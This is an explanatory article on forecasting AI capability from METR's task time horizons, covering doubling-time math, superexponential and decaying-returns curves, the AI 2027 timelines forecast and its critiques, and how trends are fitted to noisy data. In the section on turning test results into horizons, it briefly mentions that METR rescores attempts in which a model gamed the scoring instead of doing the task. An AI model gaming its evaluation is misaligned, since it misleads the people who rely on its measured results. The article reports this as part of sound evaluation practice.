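# Forecasting AI capability with doubling-time and decaying-returns models

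## What does it mean for AI capability to double?

Many forecasters measure what the best AI systems can do, estimate how long that measure takes to double, and extend the trend to a later date. Much of the data comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since used this data to predict when events such as the automation of programming will happen. Their predictions can differ by years, depending on whether they assume future doublings will take as long as past ones.

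An extrapolation of this kind needs a quantity that can go on doubling, and the usual measures of AI capability can't.

### Why benchmark scores give no long trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until they score 100%, or slightly less because some questions are faulty. Researchers call this saturation. Rein had worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and by September 2025 he thought it was mostly saturated.

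A model that scores 60% on a benchmark cannot double its score, because the maximum is 100%. A more serious problem is that the tasks in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so scores rise only during the few years in which models go from solving almost none of them to solving almost all.

METR's March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) shows this happening at both ends. On a set of very short software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scored 40%, GPT-3 scored 65% and a version of GPT-3.5 scored 95%. Every later model tested scored 97% or more, so the set can't distinguish GPT-4 from the models that followed. On seven research-engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours each, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored zero, although GPT-4o came out more than a year later. OpenAI's o3, in 2025, scored 40%. Each set can therefore measure only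 a few years of progress.

### Human working time as a scale

METR measured every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no upper limit, and it puts very different tasks on the same scale, such as answering a multiple-choice question about file names (three seconds) and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours).

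To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, with bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours and would be more affected by a few very slow attempts. They estimated the length of tasks without a successful attempt. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

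Filan pointed out to Rein that time is an odd proxy for difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who knows how. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models can already answer questions that very few people can, but they still fail at errands with many steps. His intuition is that the time a task takes a human may track something closer to the number of actions it requires. As a result, the measure barely reflects how much knowledge a task demands.

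A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. One task in METR's suite, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. The model's predicted success rate at that length is slightly below 50%. Horizons at 80% are roughly five times shorter, so the model's 80% horizon is about ten minutes. A typical task of that length is finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.

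Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes describe how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work before it stops. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its measurements, AI agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks also doesn't add up to a long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

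A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks all came from one suite, were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and were self-contained with clear criteria for success. Horizons in other fields can be very different. In a later METR post about the paper's limits, one of its main authors puts horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower, partly because models see poorly. It is harder to tell whether a horizon carries over to ordinary work inside a company.

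### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

The **doubling time** is the time a measured quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If the horizon today is *H*₀ and the doubling time *D* stays fixed, the horizon after a time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

If the doubling time *D* is in months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) each year. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3, and four months gives three doublings a year, or a factor of 8. Conversely, *D* is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months.

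Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in horizon. The last column of the table below shows how long a one-hour horizon takes to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time human work.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 8× | 7.4 years |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× | 2.5 years |
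| 3 months | 16× | 4,096× | 1.8 years |

On an ordinary chart, growth like this looks like a flat line followed by a wall. METR's best-known chart therefore uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from two seconds to four seconds is as tall as the step from four hours to eight. Taking logarithms of the formula shows what this does:

log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*D*

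When the doubling time *D* is constant, this is the equation of a straight line. The line's height at the start of the forecast is the **level**, and its **slope**, 1/*D*, is the number of doublings per unit of time. The line bends up if the doubling time shrinks and down if it grows.

### The March 2025 result

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single-step actions lasting 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure models as weak as GPT-2. Another 97 ran from a minute to about 30 hours, and the last seven were the eight-hour research problems. The team tested about a dozen frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on these tasks. A frontier model is one that sets or nearly sets the record on a measure when it comes out. They computed a horizon for each model, plotted the horizons against release date, and drew a line through them.

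On the fitted line, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days in a later revision of the paper). The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). Linear growth and a hyperbola both fitted badly. A high R² doesn't rule out a gentle bend, because when a series climbs a thousandfold, a straight line on a logarithmic axis will account for most of the variation even if the true path curves somewhat.

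The thousandfold range also makes the slope more reliable than any single point on the chart. The horizon grew from 3 seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about six years later. That is a factor of 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings at 7.2 months each. According to the METR post, GPT-2's horizon might have been half a second instead of three seconds, which would give 12.6 doublings at 5.7 months each. A sixfold error at one end therefore changes even this crude two-point estimate by only a month and a half.

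Kwa and colleagues then extrapolated the trend. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years at the measured pace. Their central estimate was therefore that AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval doesn't account for future changes in the trend or differences between the test tasks and real ones, which they thought accounted for most of the uncertainty.

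A task suite can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks, even though human time as a scale has no upper limit. Measuring a 40-hour horizon requires building tasks of about that length and finding out how long they take people. METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026. METR (2026) used it to re-estimate the long-run trend, keeping the old figures for the three earliest models, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. By May the new suite also had too few long tasks, and METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 20, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains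 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether one doubling equals another

The quantity that doubles on METR's chart is a number of human hours. Saying that capability itself has doubled would require a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. Every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it, and the same improvement in capability may change the measure more at some levels than at others.

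There is direct evidence of stretching in the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from the data. It was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart.

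A forecaster can still predict when the horizon will reach 167 hours without knowing how much ability an hour represents, as long as the trend in hours is regular. But a change in the doubling time may come from the scale rather than from a change in how fast the models are improving, and the next doubling may not take the same effort as the last.

### A second scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around saturation differently, by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Because models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Newer tests still show where a model ranks after it has maxed out the older ones. The index doesn't use human completion times, and it can cover models and subjects that METR has never tested.

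Doubling an index score has no useful meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 75. But index points can be related to doublings of the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of horizon-based forecasts, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb from the models METR has measured that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, an index rising 15 points a year matches a doubling every four months, and one rising between eight and nine points a year matches a doubling every seven months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

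The conversion is tempting for models too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived the estimate from Anthropic's internal version of such an index. By May, METR had stopped trusting its own measurements above 16 hours, about half Todd's figure. His estimate therefore depends on the rule of thumb holding in a range where nobody had reliable horizons to check it against.

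## How do the constant and changing doubling-time models work?

A doubling-time forecast starts from today's horizon and the time its next doubling will take. The forecaster then has to assume how long each later doubling will take.

### The constant-doubling model

With *T*₀ for the length of the first doubling, the constant-doubling formula from the previous section is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*₀)

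Forecasters usually want to run this backwards, to find when the horizon will reach some threshold *H*\*. The number of doublings needed is *n* = log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀), and each takes *T*₀, so the wait is

*t* = *T*₀ × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

Going from 15 minutes to 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, multiplies the horizon by 640. That is 9.3 doublings, which take 42 months at 4.5 months each. If the true starting horizon is half the forecaster's estimate, or if the threshold is doubled, reaching the threshold takes one more doubling, which adds 4.5 months. An error in *T*₀ has a larger effect because it applies to every doubling. If doublings really take 5.5 months, the threshold is reached more than nine months later.

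### Letting the doubling time change

Now suppose each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. This ratio is the **difficulty factor**. The first doubling takes *T*₀, the second *T*₀*r*, the third *T*₀*r*², and the time for *n* doublings is

*t* = *T*₀ × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n*−1))

This is a geometric series. Multiplying it by *r* moves every term along one place, so subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the two ends and leaves (1 − *r*)*t* = *T*₀(1 − *r*^*n*). Therefore

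*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*)

To find the horizon on a given date, solve for *n*. Rearranging gives *r*^*n* = 1 − (1 − *r*)*t*/*T*₀, and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln[1 − (1 − *r*)*t*/*T*₀] / ln *r*

The horizon is *H*₀ × 2^*n*, which works out as

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × [1 − (1 − *r*)*t*/*T*₀]^(ln 2/ln *r*)

When *t* equals *T*₀, the bracket equals *r*. Raising *r* to the power ln 2/ln *r* gives 2, so the horizon has doubled once, as it should. As *r* approaches 1, the formula approaches the constant-doubling model.

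### Below 1, the horizon becomes infinite

When *r* is less than 1, even an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *r* is 0.9, the next three take 4.05, about 3.6 and about 3.3 months. Ten doublings take 29 months in total, twenty take 39.5 and fifty take 44.8. The total never passes 45 months, however many doublings follow.

In general, as *n* grows, *r*^*n* shrinks to zero and the elapsed time approaches

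*t* = *T*₀/(1 − *r*)

On that date, the bracket in the formula for *H*(*t*) is zero, and since its exponent is negative, the horizon is infinite. The expression for the date contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. The horizon passes every threshold, however high, before that date.

For *r* = 0.9, the exponent is −6.58, which means the horizon doubles 6.58 times whenever the time left before the infinity point halves. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon reaches about 24 hours after 22.5 months, halfway to the infinity point, and about 2,300 hours after another 11 months.

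### Above 1, growth follows a power law

When *r* is greater than 1, the series has no finite total and there is no infinity point. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months and an *r* of 1.1, the formula becomes

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 + *t*/45)^7.27

with *t* in months. This is power-law growth: the horizon rises with a fixed power of time instead of multiplying by a fixed amount each year. It has no ceiling, but on a logarithmic axis the line keeps getting flatter. Long after the start, the next seven or so doublings take about as long as all the earlier ones put together.

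If we treat the horizon as a smooth curve and measure its doubling time at each moment, that doubling time changes by a fixed amount each month. It shrinks by about three days a month at *r* = 0.9 and lengthens by about three days a month at *r* = 1.1. At *r* = 0.9, the doubling time must therefore eventually reach zero, which is why that curve has an infinity point.

The names of these models are easy to confuse because "decay" can refer to either difficulty or returns. In a **decaying-difficulty model**, each doubling takes less time than the last, so *r* is below 1 and growth speeds up. In a **decaying-returns model**, each month of work produces less progress than the last, so *r* is above 1 and growth slows down. "A decay rate of 10%" could therefore imply either an early forecast date or a late one. Many forecasters avoid the problem by calling growth "superexponential" if it is faster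 than exponential and "subexponential" if it is slower.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast to use all three shapes is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Forecaster Eli Lifland and METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, meaning a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend. According to *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, they had forecasters and experts judge the parameters and allowed the trend itself to change.

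They began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the doubling time as of March 2025, they chose a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. The median was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months, its figure of 3.5 months for 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on another set of coding problems. That median has held up well against later data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's updated estimate of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days.

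For the shape of the curve, Lifland and Jurkovic gave these probabilities:

| Shape | Each doubling takes | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (*r* = 0.9) | 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Exponential (*r* = 1) | the same time | 45% | 50% |
| Subexponential (*r* = 1.1) | 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

Their main reason for the superexponential option was that skills such as planning might carry over from long tasks to even longer ones. Going from one hour to one week takes roughly six doublings, and so does going from one week to one year. With an *r* of 0.9, the second stretch should take about half as long as the first, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53.

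The thresholds are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours per year. Lifland's median threshold was 10 years, or 20,000 hours, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, or about 250 hours. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to 160 hours and to 20,000 hours if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It includes two values of *r* that the forecast did not use, to show how much the dates depend on *r*.

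| Difficulty factor *r* | Months to 160 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 23 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 1 | 42 | 73 | never |
| 1.1 | 64 | 168 | never |

Counting from March 2025, the 160-hour horizon arrives in July 2027 at *r* = 0.9, in September 2028 at *r* = 1 and in July 2030 at *r* = 1.1. The 20,000-hour horizon arrives in April 2028, April 2031 and early 2039, respectively. At *r* = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

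The curves are still close after one year, when the horizon is 1.9 hours at *r* = 0.9, 1.6 hours at *r* = 1 and 1.4 hours at *r* = 1.1. After three years, the horizons are about 9,900, 64 and 18 hours, respectively.

All the times in the table are proportional to the first doubling time. Across Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months, the infinity point at *r* = 0.9 ranges from 25 to 90 months. They varied the doubling time between simulations but kept *r* fixed at 0.9 whenever growth was superexponential, even though a small change in *r* also moves the dates a lot. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected to this choice. titotal also pointed out that the caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website described each doubling as 15% easier, while the simulations used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, changing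 10% to 15% brings the infinity point forward from 45 months to 30.

The probability given to each curve matters as much as the curve itself. Suppose a forecaster used Lifland's weights and 20,000-hour threshold but held everything else at its median. The superexponential curve has only 45% of the weight, so the median date comes from the exponential curve, at 73 months. Moving slightly more than five percentage points of probability to the superexponential curve would cut the median to 37 months. The median in the real simulation changes more gradually because the other parameters vary too, but it still depends heavily on a judgment about which curve is more likely.

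The published forecast adjusts these crossing times. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, far earlier than 73 months after March 2025. The simulation added a few months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and then modeled research speeding up as AI improved. As titotal stresses, that last step makes even the "exponential" option grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), measures each doubling in effective compute instead of months.

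### Does the starting horizon matter?

The infinity point, *T*₀/(1 − *r*), does not depend on the starting horizon, so a forecaster can start from almost any horizon and get nearly the same date. According to titotal, even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, superhuman coders would still arrive before the end of 2029 in the model. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

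That insensitivity follows from the formulas. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. In the constant-doubling model, these take 161 months, or more than 13 years. At *r* = 0.9, they delay the 20,000-hour crossing only from 37 months to just under 45. The superexponential runs produced the simulation's peak, so it barely moved, but the median did move because more than half the runs used other shapes.

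A realistic error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast more when *r* is higher. If the true starting horizon is 7.5 minutes instead of 15, reaching 20,000 hours takes one more doubling. This delays the crossing by less than one month at *r* = 0.9, 4.5 months at *r* = 1, and 21 months at *r* = 1.1. The extra doubling comes at the end of the series, where doublings are very short at *r* = 0.9 and very long at *r* = 1.1.

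In a later addition to the forecast, Lifland replied that the probability of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon, so anyone who starts the model at a much shorter horizon should also think superexponential growth less likely at that point.

This is a fair objection to the nanosecond test. If long tasks make the next doubling easier, the doubling time depends on the horizon rather than the date. Following the *r* = 0.9 curve back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years. The test kept it at 4.5 months, so it used a different curve from the one Lifland and Jurkovic intended.

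But the objection doesn't make the threshold more important. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years of work. Raising the threshold from 10 years to 1,200 delays the crossing by only about four months at *r* = 0.9, compared with 31 months at *r* = 1. So once a forecaster has chosen the superexponential curve, even this much uncertainty about how capable a superhuman coder must be barely changes the forecast date.

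### A curve used only up to the threshold

The curve gives an infinite horizon in December 2028. A possible defence, which titotal acknowledges, is that the curve is only an approximation over a short period. The simulation stops using it when the horizon reaches the threshold, so using the curve doesn't require believing that the horizon will become infinite. Scientists often use formulas that give absurd answers outside their intended range.

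This defence is weaker the closer the threshold is to the infinity point. At Jurkovic's median of 250 hours, reached after 29 months, the horizon is doubling about every seven weeks. At Lifland's 20,000 hours it is doubling every 25 days, and at the top of his interval every 12 days. The approximation is useful at Lifland's threshold only if the same 10% reduction in doubling time continues through 16 doublings, and most of that range can't be checked against METR's data. titotal accepts that an eventual infinity doesn't by itself make the curve invalid, but wants strong evidence for choosing this curve over others and finds none.

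In May 2025 Lifland made two changes to the growth shape. The new version made a switch to superexponential growth more likely as the horizon rose, whereas the old one decided at the start whether a simulation would be superexponential. It also allowed the rate of decay to vary. By titotal's reading, about 25% of simulations were superexponential from the start, 10% were subexponential, and nearly all the rest became superexponential later. Lifland estimated that the first change moved his median five months later and the second moved it one month later.

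A delayed switch brings back some of the influence of the starting horizon. If growth is exponential up to a horizon *H*ₛ and superexponential afterwards, the infinity point is at

*t* = *T*₀ × log₂(*H*ₛ/*H*₀) + *T*₀/(1 − *r*)

titotal plots several horizons for the switch to superexponential growth, including 0.045 months, or roughly one working day. Reaching that horizon from 15 minutes takes 22 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. With *r* = 0.9 from then on, the horizon reaches 160 hours 39 months from the start, 20,000 hours after about 54 months and infinity after 67. Each halving of the starting horizon delays all these dates by 4.5 months, as in the constant model. titotal found the delayed switch puzzling, since a recent speedup in METR's data can't be evidence for a curve that is still exponential today. Lifland reasoned that the case for superexponential growth is stronger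 at longer horizons.

### Other curves

A fixed difficulty factor is only one way for a doubling time to change. A simple alternative adds a squared term to the straight line on the logarithmic chart:

log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *Bt* + *At*²

With a positive *A*, the number of doublings per year rises by the same amount every year. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially but stays finite on every date. titotal fitted this quadratic curve and a decaying-difficulty curve to METR's data, each with three parameters. In the decaying-difficulty fit, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later one takes 8.4% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite 4.6 years after the start, before 2030. The quadratic curve reaches Lifland's 10-year threshold only in mid-2031.

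A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares a linear trend with a quadratic one, again on a logarithmic scale. Its 95% interval for reaching a 125-year horizon is June 2031 to October 2033 with the linear trend and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic trend.

A hyperbola, *H* = *A*/(*t*꜀ − *t*), also becomes infinite on a fixed date, *t*꜀. It is a special case of the decaying-difficulty model with a difficulty factor, *r*, of 0.5. The horizon doubles whenever the time left before *t*꜀ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Linear growth is the special case where *r* is 2, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Kwa and colleagues found that both curves fit poorly, which is evidence against *r* values of 0.5 and 2. It is much weaker evidence against values of 0.9 or 1.1, which produce curves far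 closer to an exponential.

A logistic curve has a ceiling, which none of the curves so far has. It is almost exponential at first, then growth slows and levels off. In Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, three researchers fitted METR's horizons with

*H*(*t*) = *γ*/(1 + e^−(*δ*₁*t* + *δ*₂))

where *γ* is the ceiling and the other two parameters set the speed and timing. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the horizon is exactly half the ceiling. They estimated that this point had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

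That date implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve at its inflection point has only one doubling left. GPT-5 came out two months later with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and such a curve passing close to that point must level off below about four and a half hours. By May 2026, the best models' horizons were too long for METR's task suite, which METR trusted up to 16 hours, so this ceiling was far too low. However, Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

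Their more elaborate model allows for several waves of progress. It splits a model's horizon into the contribution of the base model and the contribution of training it to reason step by step:

*H* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Each contribution follows its own logistic curve. Because the contributions multiply, a new technology can keep the total growing after an older one has levelled off. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of many such curves, with inflection points evenly spaced in time, grows exponentially at first, while all the curves do. Its growth then slows each time a curve levels off, and stops when the last one passes its inflection point. In between, the doubling time lengthens, as in a decaying-returns model, unless somebody invents another technology.

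When fitted to METR's data, the forecasting model places the inflection point of the base model's contribution in November 2024 and that of reasoning's contribution in June 2026. Without a further breakthrough, growth should have been slowing by the second half of 2026, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still found some capabilities growing exponentially. Either the estimated dates were too early or a new contribution was multiplying the existing ones, and the forecasting model allows for both.

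## How is a doubling time fitted to noisy benchmark data?

Every formula so far starts from a horizon *H*₀ and a doubling time *T*₀, both estimates. METR produces them by first turning each model's successes and failures into a horizon, then fitting a straight line through the horizons of the leading models.

### From test results to a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revision of METR's March 2025 paper, Kwa, West and colleagues had each model attempt each task about eight times. They counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for attempts in which a model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

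They then fit a curve to each model's results. If *L* is the time a task takes a person and *H* is the model's 50% horizon, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*k*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, as taking the logarithm of the odds makes clear:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *k* × (ln *H* − ln *L*)

When *L* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of *k*. The steepness, *k*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *H* × (1/4)^(1/*k*). For models in the paper, the 50% horizon is typically five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

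The best values of *H* and *k* are the ones that maximise the weighted log-likelihood, a sum over all tasks:

Σ *w* × [*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded and *w* is the task's weight. Confident wrong predictions lower the sum a lot. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of succeeding at a task and the model always fails it, that task adds −6.9 to the sum, compared with −0.7 if the curve had given it an even chance. A task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family (a group of similar tasks), so sixteen variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

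METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates horizons. As Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen note, the exponential growth on METR's chart is therefore a finding and doesn't come from the calculation method.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage is an ordinary linear regression. If *d*ᵢ is the date on which a developer announced model *i*, the line is

log₂ *H*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *d*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

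where *e*ᵢ is the model's distance from the line. The doubling time is 1 divided by the slope, *b*. Writing *y*ᵢ for log₂ *H*ᵢ and using bars for averages, the slope that minimises the squared distances is

*b* = Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. When they used 80% horizons instead, they got 204 days.

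An error that all the models share doesn't change this slope. Adding the same amount to every *y*ᵢ also adds it to the average *ȳ*, so *y*ᵢ − *ȳ* stays the same. Much of the error in METR's horizons is of this type, because all the models face the same tasks. If METR happened to choose tasks that were unusually easy for AI given their length, every horizon would be too long, and the line would move up without tilting. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon for this reason. The slope does change when an error affects late models more than early ones. Misjudging the lengths of the longest tasks has this effect, since only recent models can do any of them.

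### Resampling the tasks

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the existing one. For each new dataset, METR picks task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It picks tasks within each chosen family the same way, and attempts within each task. It then recalculates the horizons and the trend. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

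The levels matter because tasks in the same family resemble each other, and so do repeated attempts at the same task. The 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026 fall into only 79 families. Treating the thousands of attempts as independent would make the intervals much too narrow.

The bootstrap keeps the list of models, the recorded task lengths and the logistic shape of the curve fixed. Its range of 166 to 240 days therefore shows how the doubling time might vary if METR had drawn other tasks of the same type. Errors in the recorded lengths or a different choice of models could put the doubling time outside that range.

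### How the uncertainty grows in a forecast

Extending the line into the future adds more uncertainty. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, the 95% prediction interval for a model released on a future date *d*\* is

*ŷ* ± *q* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*d*\* − *d̄*)²/Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²)

where *ŷ* is the height of the line on that date, *n* is the number of models and *s* is their typical distance from the line: the square root of Σ*e*ᵢ²/(*n* − 2). The multiplier *q* comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for small samples, at 2.26 for 11 models and 2.78 for six.

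The 1 under the square root represents the new model's scatter around the line, and 1/*n* represents uncertainty about the line's level. The last term represents uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

Suppose 11 frontier models were released three months apart and typically lie half a doubling from the fitted trend line. For a forecast two years after the last release, the prediction interval is 1.8 doublings in each direction, or a factor of 3.6. If each doubling takes 131 days, models could reach a given time horizon about eight months earlier or later than forecast. Using only the latest six models widens the interval to 3.8 doublings in each direction, a factor of 14, and the date could be off by 16 months.

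Even these intervals are too narrow for METR's data. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, but an error they all share doesn't show up in their scatter around the line. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight, as does the revised paper's range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for reaching a 167-hour horizon.

### Which models count, and from what date

METR fits the line only to models that set a record. On the original suite, it measured 33 models and counted 17 as state of the art. A rule like this is necessary because developers keep releasing small, cheap models that don't reflect the frontier. But when measurements are noisy, a model whose horizon is overestimated is more likely to count as a record, and may keep the next model off the list. This pushes the line up, and if measurements get noisier over time, it also makes the line steeper.

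The list also depends on what METR has time to test. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. OpenAI had withdrawn two early models, GPT-3 and the original GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

The start date of the data makes a bigger difference. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the whole history. Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days for models from 2024, so two readings of METR's results for 2024 differ by six weeks per doubling. A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains so few models that a single one can change the slope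 of the fitted line. OpenAI's o3 may be such a model, since it lies further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). More time-horizon estimates of this quality may not settle whether the pace has changed or the line was always slightly curved.

### The new suite of January 2026

METR's move to its second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in effect tested how much the doubling time depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models. The doubling times below are in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

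| Models released since | Original suite | Suite 1.1 | Growth per year on suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× |

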